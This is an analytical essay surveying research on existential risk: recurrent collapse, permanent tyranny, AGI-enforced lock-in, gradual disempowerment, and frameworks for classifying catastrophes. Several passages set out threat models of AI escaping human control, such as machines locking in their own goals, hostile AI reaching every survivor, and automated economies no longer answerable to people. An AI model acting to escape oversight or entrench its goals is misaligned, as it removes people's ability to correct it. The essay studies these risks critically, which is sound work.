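A civilisation that recovers might collapse again. *The Future of Humanity* argues that this cycle could go on for ever only if its cause affected every advanced civilisation, was something none of them could realistically learn to prevent, and was never severe enough to kill everyone. Bostrom concludes that an endless cycle would need a finely balanced mechanism to keep civilisation within a fairly narrow range. The usual explanations for collapse, such as deforestation or a bureaucracy that costs more than it is worth, don't provide such a mechanism, because some later society could manage its forests or its officials better.

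Even a strong tendency to repeat weakens quickly over many cycles. Suppose that after each collapse there is a 90% chance that civilisation recovers and collapses again, and a 10% chance that the pattern ends, either in extinction or in a civilisation that lasts. The chance that it is still going after 20 cycles is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

or about 12%. After 50 cycles it is about 0.5%, and after 100 it is about 0.003%.

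The argument fails if the chance of the pattern ending falls fast enough from one cycle to the next. If that chance is 10% in the first cycle and halves each time, there is about an 81% chance that the pattern never ends. Each civilisation might use up more of the accessible fuel and soil and leave its successors less able to escape. Being poorer would not make them safer from extinction, so depletion is more likely to change how the pattern ends than to keep it going. If each cycle carries an 8% chance of lasting success and a 2% chance of extinction, the pattern will eventually end in success four times out of five, and with the two figures swapped it will end in extinction just as often. The main danger in recurrent collapse is therefore that humanity would keep risking extinction.

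Bostrom thinks that a plateau could last longer than a cycle, because a plateau can be completely static. Technical difficulty is an unlikely cause of a permanent plateau, because it would have to block every route to a posthuman condition, whether through biology, nanotechnology or artificial intelligence. A decision to stop would need worldwide support, leave no country or underground movement able to continue the research, and hold for tens of thousands of years. The most plausible way to achieve this is a very stable political system with much greater powers of surveillance and control than any government has now.

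### How tyrannies have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan asked how long such a system could last in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He noted that popular revolt had rarely ended totalitarian rule. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. In the Soviet Union and China, the worst of the terror ended after Stalin and Mao died and less brutal successors took over. Comparison with richer and freer countries also made communist leaders doubt their own system. Future technology might remove each of these threats to totalitarian rule.

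| What has weakened or ended tyrannies | Example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign enemies | Nazi Germany, 1945 | A single world government |
| The ruler's death | The Soviet Union after 1953 | A cure for ageing, or machines that keep the ruler's goals |
| Soldiers who change sides | Romania, 1989 | Police and soldiers that are machines |
| Secret organising | Poland in the 1980s | Surveillance of everyone |
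| A better example abroad | The Soviet Union in the 1980s | A single world government, or control of all information |

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He would lower that to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raise it to 25% if the number fell to one. These are one economist's guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how much he thought the risk depended on whether rival countries existed. He also worried that exaggerated fears of other catastrophes might persuade people to accept a world government.

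In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies how AI could affect the long-term future, considers "persistence skepticism", the view that the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade, including those of world wars and global dictatorships. The argument for this view relies on the historical record. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century but only about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. If technology cut the annual risk to 1 in 100,000, the regime would have a 99% chance of lasting a thousand years, but it would still almost certainly fall within a million years. To last indefinitely, a regime has to keep reducing the risk.

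Forethought describes how a dictator might extend their rule in stages. The dictator secures power for ten years and uses that time to develop ways of holding on for another twenty. Before those twenty years end, the regime acquires artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can, and uses it to make its rule permanent. Each plan only has to work until the dictator develops a better one, so none has to work for a million years. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill calls this kind of process "lock-in escape velocity."

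### What technology could and could not make permanent

Surveillance is the most familiar of these technologies, but it is probably not enough on its own to make a regime permanent. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informers in a country of about 16 million people. They knew a great deal about the opposition in 1989, yet the government fell within months. The Soviet Union would no longer send troops to protect it, and the government's own forces did not fire on the crowds. Cheap automatic surveillance would let a government watch far more people with far fewer staff, but it would still need people willing to carry out its orders, or machines that could do so.

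A cure for ageing could also prolong a dictator's rule, but it probably wouldn't make it permanent, because people also die from accidents, violence and disease. *The Future of Humanity* calculates that someone who kept a 20-year-old's risk of death would live for about a thousand years on average. At that rate, the chance of living for ten thousand years is about 0.005%. Still, Stalin might have ruled for much longer if he had not aged, and this is awkward for transhumanists because one of their main goals would remove the most common check on dictators. A ruler might also change their views over such a long life, although Forethought points out that a dictator who feared being persuaded by moral arguments could arrange never to hear them.

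Machine enforcement could remove several of the remaining weaknesses at once. Forethought relies on an argument from a 2022 report on AGI and lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Human institutions drift because each generation of officials understands the rules a little differently. An AGI enforcing a constitution could make exact copies of itself, store backups in many places, and reload the original to check that its goals had not changed.

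Suppose a regime keeps 11 copies of its goals, and each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year. Every year the machines compare the copies and repair any that disagree with the majority. The repair fails only if at least six copies become corrupted in the same year, and the probability of that is about 4 in 10 billion. Over a million years, the chance of at least one such failure is about 0.04%.

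As with the groups of survivors, the result depends on the copies failing independently. A single computer virus, or one disloyal engineer with access to the whole system, could corrupt all 11 together. Accurate copying also can't settle what a rule means in a situation its writers never imagined. The machines could reload the original system and ask it, but it might not understand the new situation either. The regime would also have to give the machines its own goals in the first place. If it failed, it might lock in the machines' goals instead of its own, just as permanently.

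Lock-in might not require a world government. According to Forethought, groups that settle different star systems may each be able to hold their territory even against a much stronger attacker. Attackers would find it hard to hit a target light years away, and defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. The first division of space might then last indefinitely, along with the values of the groups that took part. Some of those groups could be tyrannies that no outsider could overthrow. But the same defences would protect free societies, so the result might be a permanent mixture of good and bad that falls short of an existential catastrophe.

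Forethought considers it "reasonably likely" that some form of lock-in will happen this century, and at least as likely as extinction. That estimate includes good lock-ins as well as bad ones, and it depends on AGI and space settlement developing as Forethought expects. The fall of past tyrannies is only weak evidence against it, because they all depended on human soldiers and mortal rulers, and none governed the whole world. But there is no direct evidence that a regime without those limits is possible. It would have to remove nearly all of them together, since a world government could still lose the loyalty of its human police, and a regime with perfectly loyal machines could still lose a war.

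The best chance to prevent a permanent tyranny may therefore come early, while the regime still depends on people who can refuse its orders. For the same reason, whether today's most powerful countries remain democracies could matter long after their present governments are gone, as Forethought argues.

### Losing influence without a coup

People might also lose control of their future without anyone seizing it, as Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's participation. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. That reason would weaken if AI did the work and fought the wars, and its owners paid the taxes.

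The effects could reinforce each other. Companies that earned most of their money from automated work might use it to lobby for laws that favored automation, while AI systems wrote more and more of what people read about those laws. Each company or government might hand over decisions to AI because its rivals were doing so, without any single system having to rebel. People could keep their formal rights long after those rights had stopped affecting anything important. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this loss of influence could become effectively irreversible and amount to an existential catastrophe.

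One objection is that people would notice they were losing control and use AI to stop it. If AI systems did what their users wanted, voters could ask them which policies threatened human control and how to organise against those policies. People can also keep political power without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work but have a great deal of influence in many democracies. This objection is strong if people keep their votes and own a fair share of the machines, but weaker for those who own nothing. Pensioners are also a doubtful precedent because they live among working relatives who expect to grow old themselves. Some governments funded by oil revenue, which have not needed much from their citizens, have given them little say.

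The argument also has to explain why people could never regain their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts gradual disempowerment as a possible route to catastrophe but argues that handing decisions to AI systems does not by itself show that the loss of influence is permanent. People might keep the right to overrule the systems, the ability to replace them, and institutions that could revise the arrangement. The loss would be existential only if none of these offered a realistic way to regain influence.

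Competition might close off those ways back, since any country that returned decisions to slower human officials could fall behind the rest. Forethought doubts that these pressures are that strong, because people in the future will probably understand them better than we do and be able to coordinate against them. They would have to agree while they could still enforce an agreement. A country could also keep enough trained staff to run its courts and power grid without AI, but it would have to pay them every year, and its rivals might avoid that expense.

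## Classification by cause, spread and vulnerability

Researchers have sorted catastrophes by how they happen, as well as by whether civilisation could recover, because preventing a collapse requires knowing what might start it, how it might spread and which safeguards would have to fail.

Harms from AI can be classified in endless ways, but Critch and Russell (2023) argue in *TASRA* that a classification is useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions. They give the example of sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which would cover every harm but teach nobody anything.

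### Natural, accidental, deliberate and structural causes

The simplest division is between natural risks, such as asteroids, and anthropogenic risks, which people create. Ord told Fitch that the anthropogenic risks overtook the natural ones only in the 20th century, with the atomic bomb. The division is a rough guide to prevention, since an agreement between governments can stop a weapon from being built but can't stop an asteroid. It helps less once a disaster has begun, because hospitals would treat patients the same way whether a virus came from a bat or a laboratory.

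People often divide anthropogenic risks into accidents and misuse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) also describes structural risks, which arise from how the parts of a complicated system fit together, even when every part works as intended. In a supply chain with no slack, a small delay can set off failures that bring down the whole chain. Checking customers' identities may prevent misuse, and investigating past failures may prevent accidents, but neither does much about structural risks, which may require changing how companies or countries depend on each other. Real cases can combine all three. A company racing its rivals might skip a safety test and release an AI system that mistakenly gives out dangerous instructions, which a terrorist then follows.

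Risks also differ in whether they grow with time. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines a state risk as one that comes from being in a particular condition, and a step risk as one that comes from moving into a new condition. It credits the distinction mainly to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). If nuclear arsenals carried a 1% chance of all-out war each year, the chance of a war would be about 10% over ten years and nearly 40% over fifty, which is a reason to reduce the yearly risk quickly. If building the first superintelligent machine carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, that chance would be the same whether the work took two years or twenty, unless people used the extra time to make the machine safer.

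The entry argues that natural risks are mostly state risks and people now create most of the total risk, so most existential risk comes from steps. This does not follow, because people also create state risks, such as nuclear arsenals. Engineered pandemics are hard to classify because learning to make a dangerous virus is a step, but afterwards someone could release one in any year. The conclusion is still true on Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*, but only because AI accounts for about 60% of the total.

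### Critical systems, spread and failed precautions

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) proposes describing each catastrophe by the critical system it damages, the mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and the failure to prevent or mitigate it. A large asteroid, for example, might throw up dust that winds carry around the planet. The dust would block sunlight and ruin the food supply, which is the critical system. The failure would be the lack of technology to deflect the asteroid.

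A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its present form. Such systems range from the physical conditions for life, through the cells and organs of the body, to health care and electricity. Regional damage to one of them is rarely a global catastrophe, so how a threat spreads matters as much as which system it damages. Some threats are large enough to affect the whole world directly. Others travel through air and water or along human networks, and some copy themselves, as a computer worm does on the internet or an ideology does through conversation. Self-copying threats become especially dangerous when they enter a fast network, as when an infected passenger carries a virus onto an aeroplane.

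Avin and colleagues placed eight scenarios in a grid by critical system and spread mechanism. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars appeared in the same part of the grid because all three could block sunlight and cause mass starvation. A way of producing food without sunlight would help against all of them, but someone who studied each hazard separately might underrate it. Avin and colleagues add that helping against several risks is not enough to make a measure a priority, because its cost and effectiveness also matter. They hope researchers will use the emptier parts of the grid to look for dangers nobody has yet imagined.

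The grid leaves out failures of prevention, because including them would have split every scenario into many smaller ones. A natural pandemic might spread because a government spent too little on monitoring animal diseases, while a laboratory leak might result from a careless technician, a shortage of staff or weak international inspection. Governments often need this detail most, because they can't stop viruses from travelling by air, but they can hire more inspectors and separate jobs that conflict. Before the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant, for example, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it.

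### Three layers of defence

Avin and colleagues focused on disasters that kill a large part of humanity. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) also considers how such a disaster might go on to kill everyone else. It divides the process into three stages, each with its own layer of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global and, if it does, resilience keeps some people alive and able to continue. The paper places every extinction risk in one class at each stage.

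| Stage | Class | How the risk gets through | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Natural | Nobody causes it | Asteroid |
| Origin | Unseen | A few people cause harm they did not foresee | AI that improves itself unexpectedly |
| Origin | Accident | A few people foresee the harm but do not intend it | False alarm that starts a nuclear war |
| Origin | Malicious | A few people intend the harm | Terrorists releasing a virus |
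| Origin | Latent | Many people do not know they are causing harm | Burning fossil fuels before anyone knew the effects |
| Origin | Commons | Many people know, but fail to stop together | Burning them now |
| Origin | Conflict | Many people set out to harm each other | War |
| Scaling | Large | The damage is global before anyone can respond | Asteroid |
| Scaling | Leverage | The damage grows in a few big steps | Nuclear launch |
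| Scaling | Cascading | The damage grows in many smaller steps | Epidemic |
| Final stage | Ubiquity | It reaches everywhere people could live | Gamma-ray burst |
| Final stage | Vector | People carry it with them | Pandemic |
| Final stage | Agency | Someone or something tries to reach everyone | Hostile AI |
| Final stage | Habitat | The environment can no longer support people | Dust that blocks sunlight for years |
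| Final stage | Capability | Society loses an ability it needs to survive | Collapse without recovery |

The same weapon can fall under different categories in the table. If a false alarm starts a nuclear war and the resulting nuclear winter kills everyone, the war counts as an accident that spread by leverage and destroyed the habitat. If a conventional war escalates to nuclear war and the survivors never rebuild, a later disaster may kill them. That war counts as a conflict that ended in a loss of capability. Better warning systems might prevent the first war but would do little to prevent the second.

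The remedies differ by class. Research can uncover latent harms, and international agreements can help with commons risks. For cascading risks, early detection matters most, and the response must not depend on anything the disaster would disable. For example, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer.

The model also gives a formula. Let c be the probability that a risk causes a catastrophe in some period, g the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the probability that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. The probability of extinction from that risk is

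$$p = c \times g \times e$$

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an engineered virus starts an outbreak this century, a 10% chance that the outbreak becomes a global catastrophe, and a 5% chance that the catastrophe kills everyone. The probability of extinction is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000. Halving any one of the three factors reduces it to 1 in 2,000, but the effect of subtracting a fixed amount depends on the factor. Taking four percentage points off the chance of an outbreak leaves a risk of 0.8 in 1,000, while taking them off the chance that the catastrophe kills everyone leaves 0.2 in 1,000. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend looking for the factor that people can halve the most times on a given budget.

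A probability close to 100% is usually hard to halve. A large asteroid impact would almost certainly become a global catastrophe, so it makes more sense to spend money on deflecting asteroids and securing food than on containing the damage. Where all three layers have a reasonable chance of working, the cheapest improvements in each tend to run out. Suppose the first halving in any layer costs $1 billion and each further halving in that layer costs twice as much as the last. Spending $3 billion on prevention alone would halve the risk twice, to a quarter, while spending $1 billion on each layer would halve it three times, to an eighth. With a small budget, it may still be best to concentrate on one layer.

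Halving c, g or e reduces the chance of extinction equally, but not the chance of a global catastrophe. In the virus example, the chance of a global catastrophe is c × g, or 2%. Halving c reduces that to 1%, while halving e leaves it at 2%. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today therefore has more reason to favour prevention and response than someone who cares mainly about future generations.

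One event can also weaken several layers at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights there, and the congestion made it impossible to keep taxiing planes away from those taking off. A war between great powers might similarly weaken several of the world's defences. If it raised each of the three factors by half, extinction would become about 3.4 times as likely, even if the war itself could not kill everyone.

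The formula covers only extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues exclude outcomes such as a permanent tyranny, which might get past every safeguard without killing anyone.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, first published in 2018, the legal scholars Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) object that research on existential risk has concentrated on single dramatic events. Civilisations have often declined slowly, through several problems that made each other worse. Liu and colleagues fear that a list of asteroids, wars and rogue machines leaves out such failures, and that governments may deal with everything on the list and wrongly conclude that humanity is safe.

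They borrow a formula from the study of natural disasters:

$$\text{risk} = \text{hazard} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{exposure}$$

The hazard is the outside source of harm, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in the society it strikes, such as badly built houses, and exposure is the contact between the two, such as a city on a fault line. If the houses are weak enough, a minor earthquake can destroy the city. Liu and colleagues argue that a small shock might likewise bring down a fragile civilisation, so an existential catastrophe does not need an existential hazard to cause it.

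Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how people are responsible for them. Some come with being human, such as needing food and air. Others result from omission, such as the lack of an asteroid defence, or from negligence, such as relying on a few staple crops that one disease could destroy. People maintain some vulnerabilities deliberately. A nuclear power may keep its missiles ready to launch as soon as it detects an attack, although this makes an accidental war more likely. Liu and colleagues quote the economist Kenneth Boulding's remark that weapons with no chance of going off "would not deter anybody".

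Liu and colleagues give no units for any of the three terms, so the formula is more a way of organising ideas than a calculation. The terms also overlap, since Liu and colleagues describe AI and synthetic biology as technologies that pose existential hazards but list both in their table as forms of exposure. They acknowledge that the other two terms hardly matter for a hazard as large as a physics experiment that destroyed the Earth.

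A more serious objection is that people might recover from many slow failures. Humanity survived all the local collapses that Liu and colleagues draw on. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, evidence that a disaster would be severe is not evidence that it would be permanent. The paper treats the two questions separately. If p is the probability of a catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation, and Q is the probability that humanity then avoids every permanent outcome, the existential risk from that catastrophe is

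$$p \times (1 - Q)$$

If a slow global collapse has a 20% chance of happening and a 99% chance of recovery, its existential risk is 0.2%. A sudden pandemic with a 1% chance of happening and an 80% chance of recovery carries the same risk. Slow failures can therefore matter as much as dramatic ones even if people usually recover from them, but showing that they are common is not enough to prove that they do.

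Liu and colleagues point out that formerly separate civilisations have merged into one. This makes a global collapse easier to imagine, and there might be no unharmed neighbour to help the survivors rebuild. It does not show that they would fail to rebuild on their own.

### One pandemic in three classifications

Suppose a small terrorist group releases an engineered virus that spreads for weeks before anyone falls ill. The table shows how the attack fits into each classification and some of the measures that each classification suggests.

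| Classification | Description of the pandemic | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Avin and colleagues | Damages the body and then health care; spreads by copying itself and through transport networks; gets past weak controls on dangerous biology | Control risky technologies; plan how essential services would run if people had to stay apart |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Malicious, cascading, vector | Combat extremism; detect outbreaks early; set up isolated refuges |
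| Liu and colleagues | A virus meets a society with crowded cities, heavy travel and little trust in its government | Strengthen institutions before an attack; change customs that spread disease |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask how the virus would reach the last survivors, which leads them to consider refuges. Liu and colleagues also count a lack of public investment in refuges as a vulnerability. However, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite an argument that refuges might add little because submarine crews, existing shelters and isolated peoples already provide much of the same protection. Avin and colleagues draw attention to people who survive the virus but depend for water, food and electricity on workers who have to stay at home. Measures based on vulnerability and exposure would work equally well whether the virus was natural or released, and nobody would need to know who released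 it.

The lists can also conflict. Someone who sees the pandemic mainly as a malicious risk may favour using AI to watch for terrorists. Liu and colleagues warn that the same surveillance could help a totalitarian government identify whom to repress. The surveillance might also reveal where nuclear weapons are hidden and so make deterrence less stable. A measure that halved c for the virus could therefore raise the risk from tyranny or war.

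Deciding which measure to fund first requires estimates of how much each would reduce a particular probability, and none of the three classifications provides them. Greater public trust, for example, would probably do most to reduce g, because people who trust health officials are more likely to follow their advice during an outbreak.

### Classifications made for AI

Critch and Russell classify the ways AI could harm society on a large scale by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about who was responsible, so that every case fits a category. Engineers often use a similar method to find ways a machine could fail. If no unified group was accountable for creating the technology, Critch and Russell call the cause diffusion of responsibility. If there was such a group but it did not expect a major effect on society, the result was "bigger than expected". If it expected a major effect but no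 substantial risk, the result was "worse than expected". If it foresaw the risk but did not intend harm, the cause was wilful indifference. Deliberate harm is either criminal or state weaponization, depending on who the creators were.

This classification is most useful where nobody is clearly at fault. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted and briefly wiped more than a trillion dollars off American shares. People were able to reverse the damage. Critch and Russell imagine a larger version, in which competition pushes companies to automate until mines, factories and freight firms trade mainly with each other and no longer need human workers or customers. This "production web" eventually uses up farmland, water and oxygen, although no company decided to harm anyone. Making each company's AI obey its owners would not solve the problem. Critch and Russell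 propose that some institution monitor how the systems interact across the world and whether people could still shut them down.

Their questions work less well when the creators and the users are different people. If a criminal misuses a model that a company built for ordinary customers, the criminal intended the harm, but the company may not have expected it or may not have cared. The case then fits more than one category, although the scheme is supposed to assign it to only one.

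Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of assigning it to a single category. Three of them are whether the harm is intentional, whether the model succeeds at something dangerous or fails at something useful, and whether people or AI cause the harm. The other four are whether one system or several are involved, whether the chain of causes is linear, whether the harm spreads to outsiders, and whether it is a direct effect or a later consequence. Each answer suggests measures, such as checks on customers when the harm is intentional. But the answers can be doubtful. Chin describes the use of AI to make biological and similar weapons as linear and as mostly affecting those directly involved, but epidemics are a standard example of a cascade, and most victims of an engineered pandemic would be bystanders.

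In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A decisive risk comes from a single source, such as a superintelligent machine that quickly gains control of everything it needs. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that weaken society until another shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. She thinks people who worry about superintelligence and people who worry about surveillance or disinformation have treated their concerns as separate, so they may overlook how ordinary harms could add up.

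Her main example is set in 2040. AI has put many people out of work, fake media have destroyed public trust, and household devices are easy to hack. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments can't cooperate because nobody believes what anyone says. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI system could have done all this, and every system might have passed a safety test that examined each one separately.

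Kasirzadeh says Ord supports the decisive view because Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. But Ord's point of no return could come at the end of a long decline, so his definition allows accumulative risks, even if most discussions of AI have neglected them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper from October 2026, breaks a proposed disaster into steps and examines the barriers at each one. A dangerous process has to affect the outside world, spread widely, escape efforts to stop it and cause a catastrophe from which people can't recover. Evidence for one step does not establish the next. For instance, a model may answer biology questions well without helping anyone succeed in a laboratory. Testing whether it helps requires comparing people who use the model with similar people who rely on ordinary sources.

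The paper also separates failures that share a cause from failures that spread. If a bank and a hospital each have an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. If the only cause of failure is a flaw in an AI model that they both use, the chance that both fail could be as high as 1 in 100. Using different models would reduce that danger, but it would not protect the hospital from a failure at its power supplier, for which it would need its own generator.

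Kasirzadeh's scenario is fairly convincing up to the wars. Power cuts can disrupt markets, and distrust can make it harder for governments to cooperate. The final step is weaker because she does not explain why the survivors could never rebuild. She answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is much more closely connected, citing COVID-19, a local outbreak that disrupted the whole world. But most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years, so it is better evidence that a disaster can spread than that its damage can be permanent.

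## Why transhumanists put safety before enhancement

Transhumanists became concerned with safety because of their views about what humanity might one day become. The classifications by cause don't depend on such views, so a health official or an arms inspector can use them without holding any. *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the fullest account of the transhumanists' reasoning, which runs roughly as follows.

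1. Some of the best ways of living, feeling and thinking may lie beyond the limits of present human biology.
2. People have good reason to want the chance to explore them.
3. Exploring them will take advanced technology, and so a civilisation that survives long enough to develop it.
4. Extinction, or a permanent end to humanity's development, would remove that chance for ever.
5. The combined probability of such catastrophes is substantial, and people can change it.
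6. Preventing them is therefore the first requirement of the transhumanist project.

Bostrom calls global security the "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement" of the transhumanist project. In support of the fifth premise, Bostrom (2003) writes in the *Transhumanist FAQ* that it would be "unduly optimistic" to put the chance of an existential disaster before people can become posthuman at less than 20%.

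### From posthuman life to global security

Bostrom supports the first premise by comparing humans to chimpanzees, which can't understand human ambitions or philosophy. Humans may be equally unable to imagine what a posthuman would care about. The ways of living open to us are presumably a tiny part of what the laws of physics allow. People also die too soon to find out how far they could develop. If Beethoven and Goethe had stayed healthy until today, they might have become "rigid old grumps", but they might also have kept growing as artists.

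If the range of possible lives expands, the best life in it will be at least as good as before and the worst at least as bad. Nothing guarantees that people would find the good ones.

Bostrom also has to explain why anyone should care now about lives they can't imagine. He uses the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you knew it perfectly and were thinking as clearly as possible. On this theory, posthuman life could already be one of your values, even if the idea doesn't appeal to you. But knowing it perfectly might equally lead you to reject it.

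*What is the Good of Transhumanism?* (Rubin, 2008) objects that rebuilding humanity would change what health and happiness mean in ways nobody can now comprehend, so the familiar appeal of those words can't show that the change would be good. This is a serious objection to trying to become posthuman, but a weaker one to the first premise, which says only that something valuable *may* lie beyond our limits. If people don't know what an option is worth, they have a reason to keep it open, and therefore to avoid extinction.

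Bostrom adds two conditions, technological progress and wide access. He defines technology broadly enough to include double-entry accounting, scientific peer review and legal systems. Wide access means that, ideally, everyone should have the opportunity to become posthuman. To show why this matters, he imagines someone painlessly killing all six billion people then alive and immediately replacing them with six billion similar people. He thinks this would be plainly wrong because "human beings are not disposable", and that replacing humanity with new posthumans would be wrong for similar reasons.

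The swap would lose nothing on a purely impersonal view, so Bostrom is relying here on the claims of people who already exist. It would not be an existential catastrophe either, so preventing existential catastrophes does not protect everything he wants to protect. The goal of wide access is also in tension with caution, since people die every day without the technologies he hopes for.

The transhumanist project needs both security and technological progress, so it isn't obvious why security should rank first. The best reason is that people can make up for a delay in progress but can't undo extinction. They couldn't undo a permanent halt to technology either, but Bostrom counts such a halt as an existential catastrophe, so "security" in his sense includes preventing one.

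Bostrom writes that people must avoid existential catastrophe "at any cost", but he must think some existential risks are acceptable, because elsewhere in the same essay he asks only that exploration should not impose "unacceptable" ones. Taken literally, "at any cost" would forbid any new technology that added the slightest risk, and Rubin remarks that a project that had to wait for global security "could wait a very long time indeed".

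### Why ordinary risk management fails

Societies have learned to manage floods, epidemics and industrial accidents largely by trial and error. They see what goes wrong, limit the damage and do better next time. In 2002 Bostrom argued that this can't work for existential risks, because there is no next time. People have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it before it has ever happened.

A record of past safety is also a poor guide, because even a serious hazard can go decades without causing a disaster. People can eventually learn from the record how often survivable disasters happen, but anyone looking back will always find that no disaster has killed everyone. Bostrom warns against concluding from our ancestors' survival that humanity is hard to kill.

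People can still learn from smaller disasters. Bostrom recommends rehearsing quarantines and stockpiling medicines, which would help in both a limited epidemic and one that threatened everyone. Each limited epidemic tests these measures. Trial and error fails completely only when the first serious failure could end humanity, as with a self-copying machine that escapes and consumes the biosphere.

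Bostrom also argues that neither evolution nor culture has prepared people for existential risks. Dangerous animals, hostile tribes and poisonous food shaped human fears, but nobody has witnessed an existential catastrophe. Stories may also mislead people. Films often show heroes defeating a robot invasion but hardly ever show everyone suddenly dying, because that would be dull to watch, so viewers may come to think sudden extinction is far-fetched.

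This is a reason to distrust intuitions about existential risk, but not to assume that people underestimate it. If films make robot uprisings seem familiar, people may overestimate that danger. Bostrom accepts that the evidence on how people misjudge risks is ambiguous.

The third difficulty is that protection from existential risk is a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they helped to pay for it. A company can't easily sell people protection that they will get anyway, and each country has an incentive to leave the expense to others.

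Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and brings benefits worth $100 billion, spread evenly over the world's people. A country with 5% of the population would gain only $5 billion, so it wouldn't pay for the programme alone. A country with 20% of the population would gain $20 billion and would pay. But if nine-tenths of the benefit goes to people not yet born, that country's living citizens would gain only $2 billion, and it wouldn't pay either.

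The example also shows that a public good can still be provided, at least in part. The United States pays for much of the search for dangerous asteroids, which also protects every other country, because the search is cheap enough to be worthwhile for one rich country. The problem is worst for expensive measures and for those that need every country's cooperation, such as controls on a weapon that anyone could build. Bostrom concludes that countries need a way to share the costs, and that national sovereignty is no excuse for ignoring a major existential risk.

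None of these three arguments mentions posthumans. Someone who found the whole idea of enhancement repellent could accept all of them.

### Joy's proposal and the replies to it

Bill Joy, who called for relinquishment in 2000, agreed with Bostrom about much of the danger, and in his 2002 paper Bostrom thanks him for discussions. In *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, the text of an October 1999 talk, Joy (2000) pointed out that 20th-century weapons of mass destruction often required large industrial plants or rare expertise, whereas small groups would be able to use the new technologies. This would make the technologies much harder to control. In the talk he asked only for a discussion of "what we want to become". By April 2000, when his article appeared in *Wired*, he had decided that people should stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge.

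In the FAQ, Bostrom lists critics' main replies to Joy. These replies are stronger against a ban on whole fields of research than against a narrower ban.

Their first reply is that a worldwide ban is unrealistic. In 2002 Bostrom had explained why gaps in a ban matter more for some technologies than for others. Governments can protect the ozone layer even if a few factories break the rules, but one breach of a ban on destructive replicators could end the world.

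Even then, a leaky ban might be worth having. Suppose a ban cuts the chance of a fatal release from 10% a year to 1%. Over twenty years, the chance of disaster falls from 88% to 18%, which might give people time to build a defence. Rubin makes a similar point about nuclear weapons. Efforts to stop their spread have not entirely succeeded, but hardly anyone concludes that governments should publish the plans online. He adds that in 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a major ally of the transhumanists, joined Joy in opposing the publication of the 1918 flu virus's genome.

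Bostrom's own policy also depends on worldwide enforcement. He imagines that a leading laboratory has built an assembler, that designs for dangerous replicators are already online, and that a defence is still years away. He would have a coalition of countries restrict and monitor the use of assemblers and, if persuasion failed, use force against any country that refused to join. Unlike Joy's ban, the restrictions would be temporary and would let people keep using the technology under control, so more countries might agree to them. But it is hard to see how anyone could enforce them if nobody can enforce a ban.

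The critics also replied that a ban would deprive people of enormous benefits. The philosopher Max More stresses this in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), where he describes ageing and death as the "serial extinction of humanity", one person at a time. But for a transhumanist who puts avoiding existential catastrophe above everything else, no ordinary benefit could outweigh a gain in safety. The reply works for such a person only if the lost benefits are so large and permanent that losing them is itself an existential catastrophe.

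Another reply was that the poorest people may be willing to accept more risk from technologies that could improve their lives. That may well be true of an experimental medicine, where the patient takes the risk, but existential risk falls on everyone, including people who would never agree to it and people who don't yet exist. Bostrom also expects the greatest early benefits of new technology to go to those who already have money and skills.

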